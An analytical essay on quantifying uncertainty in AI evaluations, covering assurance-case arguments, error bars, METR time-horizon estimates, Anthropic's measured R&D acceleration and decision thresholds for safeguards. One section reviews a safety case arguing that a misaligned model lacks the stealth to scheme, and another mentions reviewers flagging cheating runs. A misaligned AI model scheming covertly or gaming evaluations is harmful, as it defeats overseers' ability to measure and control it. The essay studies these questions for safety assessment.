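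Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, use Fréchet bounds, which give the range a combined probability can take when nobody knows how its parts are related. In the cyberattack example, that range runs from zero to 0.6, the probability of the weakest claim, so the probabilities of the separate claims barely constrain the overall confidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby treat probability as an additional tool. Their main standard is *indefeasibility*, which means that no credible doubt remains that could change an argument's conclusion. *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) takes this standard from epistemology. It applies the test for dropping an error term to a whole argument.

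Counting the doubts that developers have resolved is a poor substitute for this standard. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal to report resolved doubts as "x out of y". Even if nine of ten doubts are resolved, the tenth could be enough to overturn the case.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) applies the indefeasibility standard to a published argument about Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the argument, a misaligned model would need both awareness of its situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm, and Gemini lacks at least one of them. The evidence for the second claim comes from tests on which Gemini did badly.

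The problem the reviewers found in the first half is that severe harm may not require stealth. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital caused losses of more than $460 million in 45 minutes. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. Neither incident involved stealth. More test results on stealth would make the second half more certain but would not fix the problem in the first, just as a more precise estimate of P(X | A) does not change P(not A).

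The reviewers chose not to put probabilities on the evidence in their main text. They considered the inputs too subjective, and the tests overlapped too much to count as independent. Instead they used five grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They found moderate confirmation that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on the test tasks, but only weak confirmation that it lacked such stealth in real use.

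Google DeepMind listed several doubts about its own argument but expected the argument to hold for the near future anyway. It neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable, so the reviewers could not assess confidence in the conclusion. The problem extends beyond one company, as *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) calls its own example safety case too immature to yield confidence figures.

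Grades avoid false precision, but they don't show whether the remaining doubt is small enough given the possible harm. Weak confirmation might be enough to justify releasing a translation tool, but not giving a model control over critical software. Developers can help decision-makers judge the remaining doubt by stating how large each dropped error term could be without overturning their claim, even when they can't estimate the term itself.

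### Conditions for dropping a term

| Kind of error | Safe to drop if | Unsafe to drop if |
|---|---|---|
| Independent random error | It is under a third of the largest error, and there are only a few like it | There are many like it, or it is correlated with the largest |
| Bias | It is under a third of the standard error | The test grows, or someone pools the results |
| Several biases | Their largest possible sum leaves the claim intact | Evaluators have checked them only one at a time |
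| Error shared by two models | It changes both scores equally | It affects one model more than the other |
| Error in a series of time horizons | It is the same proportion for every model, and the claim is about the growth rate | It grows with capability, or the claim is about a date |
| False positives from a grader | The counted outcome is much more common than false alarms | The outcome is rare |
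| Error rate per step | The task has few steps, or tests cover its full length | Evaluators extrapolate from single steps to long tasks |
| Failure rate per use | Expected failures over all uses are acceptable | Millions of uses turn a tiny rate into many failures |
| Chance that the argument is unsound | That chance times the risk in that case is far below the stated risk | The stated risk is tiny and rests on one argument |
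| Error nobody has measured | Evidence or logic gives it a limit too small to matter | The only reason to drop it is that its size is unknown |

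## What evaluation reports say about their uncertainty

Readers can judge whether evaluators were right to ignore an error only if the published report mentions it. Many reports don't even give an interval for sampling error. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmark papers from leading machine learning and natural language processing conferences and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

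### Counts of what reports leave out

The 16% figure is itself subject to error, because an AI model did the first screening of papers and one expert then read most of those that remained. When a second expert reread 46 of them, agreement across all the review's questions averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But even if the figure were 30 percentage points too low, most papers would still give no measure of uncertainty. A bigger limitation is that the review covers conference papers up to 2024, not the documents that companies publish with new models.

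An interval for generalized accuracy also assumes that the questions resemble random draws from a wider population. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling to choose their questions.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, audited about 102,000 results for 5,816 models, including results that developers reported themselves. They looked at test settings and sources rather than intervals. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the prompt. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported a result, the outside groups' records contained 16.6% of these settings and the developers' contained none. The audit relies on a community database, which may lack some settings that the original reports included.

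For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Those cases may not be typical, but they suggest that differences in how organisations run a test can easily change scores by more than the sampling error on a large benchmark.

News reports often give only the score. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the best models were "roughly 67%" accurate on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with a US government centre. If the questions are independent and each model answered them once, the standard error is 1.9 points and the 95% interval is 63% to 71%. Readers can calculate this from the article, but they can't tell how accurate the grading was or how much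 a different prompt would change the score. Scale tested about 30 models, so the top scores are probably partly due to luck.

### What METR publishes about its errors

METR's public list of time horizons comes with far more explanation. METR now runs each model six times on every task. AI models and keyword searches flag possible cheating, and several people review the flagged runs before METR settles the scores. The 95% intervals cover only sampling error, and METR describes the other errors in prose, with varying precision:

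| Source of error | What METR publishes about it |
|---|---|
| Choice of tasks and variation between runs | A 95% interval |
| Shape of the fitted curve | Estimates of its size, in a separate note |
| Conventions for timing people | A rough size (it could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25) |
| Timed people's unfamiliarity with the project | A direction (listed times are probably too long for an expert who knows the project) |
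| Kinds of work outside the test | A warning that horizons may differ by several orders of magnitude |
| Horizons above 16 hours | A notice that these measurements are unreliable |

METR warned in its January note that many people overstate the precision of its measurements. In the same note, one of the main developers of the measurement method wrote that they had "no idea" whether the true time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

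The list is also not a random sample of models, because METR publishes a horizon only once it has an estimate it can "stand behind". In May 2026 it had none for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR says its capacity is limited, but this rule could also leave out the models that are hardest to measure. A dated change log lets readers check whether a quoted horizon predates METR's March correction of its regularization mistake.

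Details can change when another site republishes a result. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures from METR. It first describes a horizon as based on the longest task a model can complete, then explains the fitted curve, which is a different definition. A model that solved one 30-hour task but failed most 10-hour tasks would have a horizon of 30 hours by the first definition and less than 10 by the second. The page also reports about eight runs per task instead of six, which makes little difference to the precision. The same horizon on both sites isn't independent confirmation, because only METR measured it.

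### One result with five error bars

Even when a report includes a "±", readers may not know what it means. Suppose a model answers the same 500 independent questions in five separate runs. (This example is hypothetical.) Its average score is 70%, and the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points. The evaluators could correctly report any of these:

| Reported result | What the ± stands for |
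|---|---|
| 70% ± 0.7 | One standard error, for variation between runs only |
| 70% ± 1.5 | The standard deviation between single runs |
| 70% ± 1.9 | A 95% interval, for variation between runs only |
| 70% ± 1.5 | One standard error, for the choice of questions and variation between runs |
| 70% ± 3.0 | A 95% interval, for the choice of questions and variation between runs |

The widest of the five is more than four times the narrowest, and two are identical but mean different things. Bean and colleagues note with approval that the paper on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared models over multiple runs and gave standard deviations. Those standard deviations don't include the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

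Readers who confuse one standard error with a 95% interval can also misjudge comparisons between models. Suppose two models have equal standard errors and independent results, and the ends of their error bars just touch. If the bars show 95% intervals, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than 1% of the time. If they show one standard error, chance alone would produce such a gap about 16% of the time.

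A symmetric error bar can also extend past 0% or 100%, which is a sign that the evaluators should have used another method. Some charts cut the bar off at the limit, but this leaves the other end wrong. For 29 correct answers out of 30, cutting off the symmetric interval at 100% gives 90% to 100%, while the Wilson interval is 83% to 99%.

### Results beyond a test's range

In May 2026, METR published a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, the 50% time horizon was at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. These figures appear to conflict, because the interval includes values below 16 hours.

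METR added the model to its list on the same day as the notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The 16 hours is therefore best read as the top of the range METR trusts, and "at least" means the estimate reached or passed it. It isn't a 95% lower limit, because sampling error means the true horizon could be as low as 8.5 hours. The 55 hours is weaker evidence than the 8.5, because it depends on extending the fitted curve beyond the longest tasks in the suite. A clearer report would be: "The estimate is above 16 hours, the longest horizon this test can measure reliably. Sampling error allows values down to 8.5 hours, and the test can't set a reliable upper limit."

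Statisticians call a value *censored* if they know only that it lies beyond some limit. Plotting it at the limit makes it look like an ordinary measurement. If a model's true horizon were 32 hours, a point at 16 would be one doubling too low, which would put the model 4 months behind its real place on a trend that doubles every 4 months. Leaving the model out also distorts the trend, because the models that exceed the range are the most capable ones. An analyst can avoid both problems by fitting the trend line by maximum likelihood, using the probability of the observed horizon for each measured model and the probability of any horizon above 16 hours for each censored one.

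A censored result gives little information about recent growth. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. Even if that estimate were exact, the interval for Mythos Preview would run from half a doubling below it to 2.2 doublings above it.

### NIST's draft guidance and its critics

In January 2026, NIST published a draft of AI 800-2, voluntary guidance for people who run automated benchmarks. The draft has three parts, on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against claims that go beyond what a benchmark was meant to measure.

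The Princeton researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* describes the reporting practices in more detail. The draft names two sources of variation that add together, the randomness in a model's answers and the choice of questions. It also cautions that an analysis may not account for others, such as the format of the prompt. It suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual questions as well as totals, and it describes the release of full transcripts as an emerging practice. (NIST's later report AI 800-3, by Keller and colleagues, adds the distinction between benchmark and generalized accuracy.)

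The draft treats the number of runs per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want the final version to make repeated runs a basic requirement, and they run each task five times themselves. They also want reports to include how much results vary on each task, how performance changes when someone rewords the instructions or a tool fails, and how severe the worst failures are. They point out that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone.

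Their evidence, which they call preliminary, comes from 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs. Their request for tests with reworded instructions addresses a real gap in error bars, because an interval based on a single wording omits the variation between wordings. Most of their other requests are about measuring different quantities. For example, two agents can have the same accuracy and the same interval even if one's failures are all formatting mistakes and the other's include deleted databases, and a better interval would not reveal the difference. Zhou and colleagues found that repetition narrows a typical interval only a little, so five runs per task are also easier to justify as a measure of consistency than as a way to make one model's score more precise.

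*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft but leaves the interpretation of results out of its scope. Its instructions include checking automated graders against human marks on a representative sample and recording every change made while tuning a test. Evaluators who follow it will have much of what they need to describe their errors, but it gives no method for turning those records into a qualified claim.

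### The case for short reports

Long reports have drawbacks. Reuel and colleagues observe that checklists and forms take evaluators a lot of effort and repeat work done elsewhere, and that few have adopted them. Many readers also aren't statisticians. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asks NIST to acknowledge non-technical people who use evaluation results, which increasingly inform certification, regulatory compliance and insurance. An insurer might assume that a "95% interval" includes every possible error, when most intervals cover only sampling error. A rounded number could mislead that reader less than a precise-looking range.

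If one model scored 67% on DualChem's 600 questions and another scored 65%, the 2-point lead could easily be chance, because the standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points if the results are independent, or 1.9 if they correlate at 0.5. Many people who saw only the scores would still conclude that the first model was better. NIST argues that accurate claims about AI systems require honest communication of uncertainty, and notes that some benchmark results are reported without error bars.

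Evaluators can report uncertainty honestly and briefly. "The two models are too close to separate" is shorter than two scores with intervals, and harder to misread. Evaluators still have to calculate the interval first, and they should publish the calculation so readers can check it. Reuel and colleagues' system similarly has one view of the same record for researchers and another for policy readers.

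### A complete statement of one score

Suppose a report contains only the sentence "The model scores 80% on our reading test." The test has 200 questions about 40 passages, and the grader accepted 160 answers in a single run. (The example is hypothetical.)

The evaluators reread all 40 rejected answers and find that four were correct, which raises the score to 82%. They also reread 50 of the accepted answers, chosen at random, and find no mistakes. By the 3/n rule, up to 6% of the accepted answers could still be wrong, or about 5 points of the score. The clustered standard error is 4.7 points. Finally, they run the test again with ten times the token limit, and the score rises by 3 points. They can now write:

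> The model answered 164 of 200 exam-style reading questions correctly (82%) in one run, with a limit of 10,000 tokens per question. The 95% interval for its accuracy on similar questions is 73% to 91%. This interval allows for the choice of passages and questions and for variation between runs, but not for wrong answers that the grader accepted, which could make the score up to 5 points too high. A run with ten times the token limit scored 3 points higher, which could be due to chance. We have not tested whether the model saw these questions in training, or how well it reads other kinds of text.

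If the model hadn't memorised the questions, a company that needs at least 60% accuracy on similar texts could accept this result, because subtracting 5 points from the low end of the interval still leaves 68%. To tell whether the model is better than a rival that scored 79%, a company would need both models' answers to the same questions.

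## Estimates close to a decision threshold

When an estimate is below the threshold, we can rule out that the model has crossed it only if the upper end of the uncertainty interval is also below the threshold.

Suppose a developer will add safeguards once a model can complete 60% of a given kind of dangerous task. (This example and others without a named source are hypothetical.) The model completes 52 of 100 tasks, which gives a 95% interval of 42% to 62%. The estimate is below the threshold, but the developer can't rule out that the model has reached it. If the model had completed 208 of 400 tasks, the interval would be 47% to 57%, and the developer could reasonably rule that out if sampling were the only source of error. But if better elicitation might add 5 points, the upper end is 62% again.

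The developer can conclude that the model *has* crossed the threshold only if the lower end of the interval is above 60%. If the interval includes the threshold, the result is inconclusive, but the developer still has to decide what to do.

### Weighing a missed crossing against a false alarm

Let P be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. Let M be the cost of doing nothing if it has, and F the cost of acting if it hasn't. Doing nothing then has an expected cost of P × M, and acting has an expected cost of (1 − P) × F. Acting is cheaper if

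P > F/(F + M)

| Cost of a missed crossing, compared with a false alarm | Act if the chance of a crossing is above |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 4 times as high | 20% |
| 9 times as high | 10% |
| 39 times as high | 2.5% |
| 99 times as high | 1% |

A developer that acts only when the estimate exceeds the threshold acts once the probability of a crossing reaches about 50%, so it implicitly treats missing a crossing and acting unnecessarily as equally bad. If it instead acts unless the whole 95% interval is below the threshold, it acts once that probability reaches about 2.5%, as if missing a crossing were 39 times as bad as acting unnecessarily.

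In the example with 100 tasks, the chance that the true rate is above 60% is about 5%, if every rate was equally plausible before the test. The developer should then act if a missed crossing would do at least 19 times as much harm as a false alarm.

F, the probability of a crossing above which a safeguard is worth using, depends on the safeguard. If extra monitoring costs a hundredth as much as a missed crossing, it is worth starting once that probability reaches 1%. A pause in training that costs a third as much as a missed crossing is worth it only above 25%. It can therefore make sense for a single threshold to trigger cheap measures at a much lower probability than expensive ones.

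### Anthropic's threshold of a doubled pace

Anthropic has a threshold for how much AI speeds up its own research. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes it as the point where Anthropic's AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. By then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its AI development closely.

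Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR agreed with this conclusion but judged the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

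The miscount probably mattered less than the sample size. If 20 randomly chosen employees all answered "no", up to 14% of all staff could still disagree. With 19 answers, that limit would be 15%. Neither figure accounts for the chance that the staff are wrong about what the model can do.

METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. It would probably have disagreed given only the evidence in the original report.

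In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version of the same report that METR was allowed to read. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in that version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

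The public statement was true of the estimate, but readers could easily take it to mean that Anthropic had ruled out a doubling. A 95% interval around 1.97 would end below 2 only if the standard error were less than 0.8% of the estimate. The interval METR published in November implies a standard error of about 16%, roughly 20 times that limit. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

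METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed what METR calls the company's early-warning threshold. Both can be true because an early-warning threshold should trigger before the danger is high.

### Measuring acceleration from two slopes

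METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, and published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. Its main public estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the simplest form of the method, an analyst plots the scores of Anthropic's leading models against time and fits one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones. Then

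acceleration = slope of the later line / slope of the earlier line

Anthropic estimates a slope of about 13.6 points per year for its eight leading models up to Opus 4.6. If that was the old rate, a 1.9-fold acceleration would raise it to about 26 points per year.

The Indian Express reports that METR estimated scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. That wider range is a judgement based on all the evidence, including non-public evidence, so it isn't a 95% confidence interval.

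A log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, gives a rough probability that the true ratio is above 2. The width of METR's interval implies a standard error of log(2.8/1.5)/3.92 = 0.159 on that scale. With the curve centred on 1.9,

P(ratio > 2) = 1 − Φ(log(2/1.9)/0.159) = 37%

This illustration depends on where the curve is centred. Even on a logarithmic scale, METR's interval extends further above 1.9 than below it, and its midpoint is 2.05. A curve centred there gives 56%. But anyone who considers a missed crossing at least twice as bad as a false alarm should act under either curve.

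Changing which models are included moves the estimate by more than the gap between 1.9 and 2. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given an acceleration of 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. The method also counts only models that set a new record. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was just 1 point above the old trend line, and it didn't affect the ratio because the earlier Claude Mythos Preview had scored higher.

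An error in the earlier slope matters as much as one in the later slope. Infobae reports that METR thinks Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 10% higher than the one METR used, the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one falls from 1.9 to 1.7. METR also warns that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other work.

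The ratio also may not measure quite the same quantity as the threshold. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty. If only that part counts toward the threshold, the extra 0.9 falls to 0.72, which gives a speed-up of about 1.7. But applying the same share to the upper end of METR's interval gives 2.4, so Anthropic still couldn't rule out that the speed-up had crossed the threshold.

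### Ord's objection

Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, reads the test scores differently. According to Rodriguez, he points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for the jump, he finds that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

Anthropic's numbers make this plausible. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the old trend line, a level the trend would have reached about five months later. At 1.9 times the old rate, scores would rise by 25.8 points in a year. If 5.8 of those points were a one-off gain, the remaining 20 would be 1.5 times the old rate.

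An analyst can separate a one-off jump from faster growth by adding a jump J to the later line:

score = a + b₁t for models before the break

score = a + b₁t₀ + J + b₂(t − t₀) for models after it

Here t₀ is the date of the break, b₁ and b₂ are the two slopes, and the acceleration is b₂/b₁. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* applies the same idea to models trained to reason at length. One of its fits uses separate lines for reasoning models and other models, so both the level and the slope can differ.

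The extra flexibility makes b₂ much less precise. Suppose there are five later models, evenly spaced in time, with the first one interval after the break. If the earlier models fix the starting point of the later line, the variance of b₂ is proportional to 1/(1² + 2² + 3² + 4² + 5²) = 1/55. If the data must also determine J, the variance is proportional to 1/(2² + 1² + 0² + 1² + 2²) = 1/10, which makes the standard error 2.3 times as large.

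The next table shows what each estimate would imply if it had the same relative standard error as METR's, except in the last row.

| Estimate of the acceleration | Chance that it exceeds 2 | Act if a missed crossing is at least this many times as costly as a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 (Haiku 5.5 documentation) | 15% | 5.5 |
| 1.9 (METR) | 37% | 1.7 |
| 1.97 (from the private August figures) | 46% | 1.2 |
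| 1.4 (Ord) | 1% | 79 |
| 1.4, with twice the standard error | 13% | 6.6 |

If Ord's estimate were as precise as METR's, the upper end of its interval would be 1.9, just low enough to rule out a doubling. With twice the standard error, the upper end would be 2.6, and a doubling would not be ruled out. Someone who gave equal weight to METR's reading and this less precise version of Ord's would put the chance of a crossing at about 25%, and should act if a missed crossing is at least three times as bad as a false alarm.

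In one of several replies to Ord, the newsletter writer thezvi accepts that the scores of public models could show a single jump at Mythos followed by growth at the old rate, but argues that the unreleased models are too strong for that explanation. METR had scores for three such models, whose training finished between July and October. These scores are good evidence against a jump followed by no acceleration, but weaker evidence against Ord's figure of 1.4, which already includes some acceleration.

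METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which makes it less likely that Anthropic achieved the improvement simply by using more hardware. This doesn't fully answer Ord, because a company could concentrate its compute in one unusually large run without increasing its total compute any faster than before.

Rodriguez reports that METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods and benchmarks, and without certain models. Almost every version still gave a result of about 2, according to Rodriguez. Changing the benchmarks doesn't test Ord's explanation, though, because a larger model would probably do better on most of them.

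The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that test scores were the main evidence Anthropic allowed METR to publish, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. If he is right, Ord's objection weakens the public case for a doubling more than it weakens METR's own case.

### Evidence the public can't check

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose that it had relied on redacted material. It says that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

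Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining what caused the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could help other developers go faster. Outsiders still can't test whether the redacted evidence supports 2 better than 1.4, so they have to decide how far to trust METR's judgement.

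Mother Jones reports that critics question whether METR can act as a check on Anthropic when its access depends on the company's cooperation. METR takes no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, but AI companies give it access to models and free use of them. METR concluded that Anthropic's public August report understated the acceleration, although such dependence would be more likely to make an evaluator too lenient.

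Some of the evidence that did become public is weak. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR gave these answers very little weight, because people had put little effort into them and individual productivity differs from the pace of a whole company. If AI speeds up a share a of the work 12-fold and leaves the rest unchanged, then

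overall speed-up = 1/(1 − a + a/12)

Overall speed would double if a were only 55%, and would increase 1.4-fold if a were 30%. Even an accurate 12-fold figure would therefore be compatible with either METR's estimate or Ord's.

According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed its threshold. It based this on the current pace and on what it expects from its next models, and it was still evaluating the implications. The statement doesn't conflict with a measured ratio of 1.9, because the company included expected models. It also doesn't prove that the August statement was false, since the pace may have increased since then.

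Measurements of acceleration also tend to be out of date. In its October prospectus, quoted in Mint's *Anthropic warns of ‘catastrophic threat to humanity’*, Anthropic warned that much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators". A slope fitted to a year of results gives the average pace over that year, so if the pace rose steadily from 1.4 to 2.4 times the old rate, the slope would give 1.9 even though the current pace was above 2.

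### A biology trial without a clear effect

A decision can also be close when a study finds no significant effect. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks related to producing viruses. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

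These percentages are 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76, so one more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal. Their ratio is 0.8, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.2 to 2.8. If AI had truly doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference less than a third of the time. An 80% chance of detecting such a doubling would require about 320 people in each group.

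The researchers also used a Bayesian model to combine results from the separate tasks, which many more people completed. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This doesn't contradict the AI group's lower completion rate, because the two results measure different things and the completion rates are based on only nine successes.

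If the uncertainty is roughly log-normal, there is about an 85% chance that AI helped at least a little on a typical task, a 13% chance that it at least doubled success, and less than a 1% chance that it tripled it. The trial is therefore good evidence against a threefold effect on such tasks for novices using those models. It doesn't show that AI had no effect, and it can't rule out a doubling. If a doubling were the threshold for stronger safeguards, a developer should add them when wrongly leaving them out would be at least seven times as bad as adding them unnecessarily.

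The trial provides much weaker evidence about other people and later models. Someone with laboratory training might benefit more from the same advice, or might not need it. Better models could raise the effect above 2.62 without contradicting the trial, because the interval covers only uncertainty about the effect of the models participants used.

### Safety margins and needless alarms

A developer that waits until a model has clearly crossed a threshold may have no time left to prepare. Several safety frameworks therefore let developers act early. As a precaution, OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as "High capability" in biology without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used "alert thresholds", meant to show that a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests.

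The size of a margin should depend on how fast the ability grows, how long safeguards take to prepare and how imprecise the test is. Let T be the threshold, D the doubling time, w the time between tests, s the time needed to put safeguards in place, and k the upper end of the interval divided by the estimate. The developer should start work when the estimate reaches

alarm level = T / (k × 2^((w + s)/D))

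Suppose a developer needs new safeguards in place before a model's time horizon reaches 40 hours. Horizons double every 4 months, the developer tests every 3 months, and the safeguards take 3 months to build. If the upper end of the uncertainty interval is 2.3 times the estimate, the developer needs to start building the safeguards once the estimate reaches about 6 hours.

One objection to such wide margins is that they cause needless alarms. If the estimate of 6 hours is accurate, the model line won't reach 40 hours for another 11 months, and the safeguards will be ready 8 months early. During those 8 months, the safeguards may slow research or block legitimate users. Staff could also learn to ignore alarms if they are frequent.

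A high share of false alarms doesn't by itself show that the margin is too wide. If a missed crossing is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a developer should act once the chance of a crossing reaches 10%, and nine in ten alarms at that level will be false. The objection is stronger when a developer has set the margin without estimating how bad either error would be, or when the safeguards are expensive and the developer could have started with cheaper ones.

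More precise tests can reduce needless alarms without increasing the risk of a missed crossing. Of the 11 months in the example, 6 allow for building safeguards and for the gap between tests, and almost 5 allow for measurement error. If longer tasks and better human timings reduced k from 2.3 to 1.3, the alarm level would rise to about 11 hours, and the developer could start more than 3 months later with the same protection.
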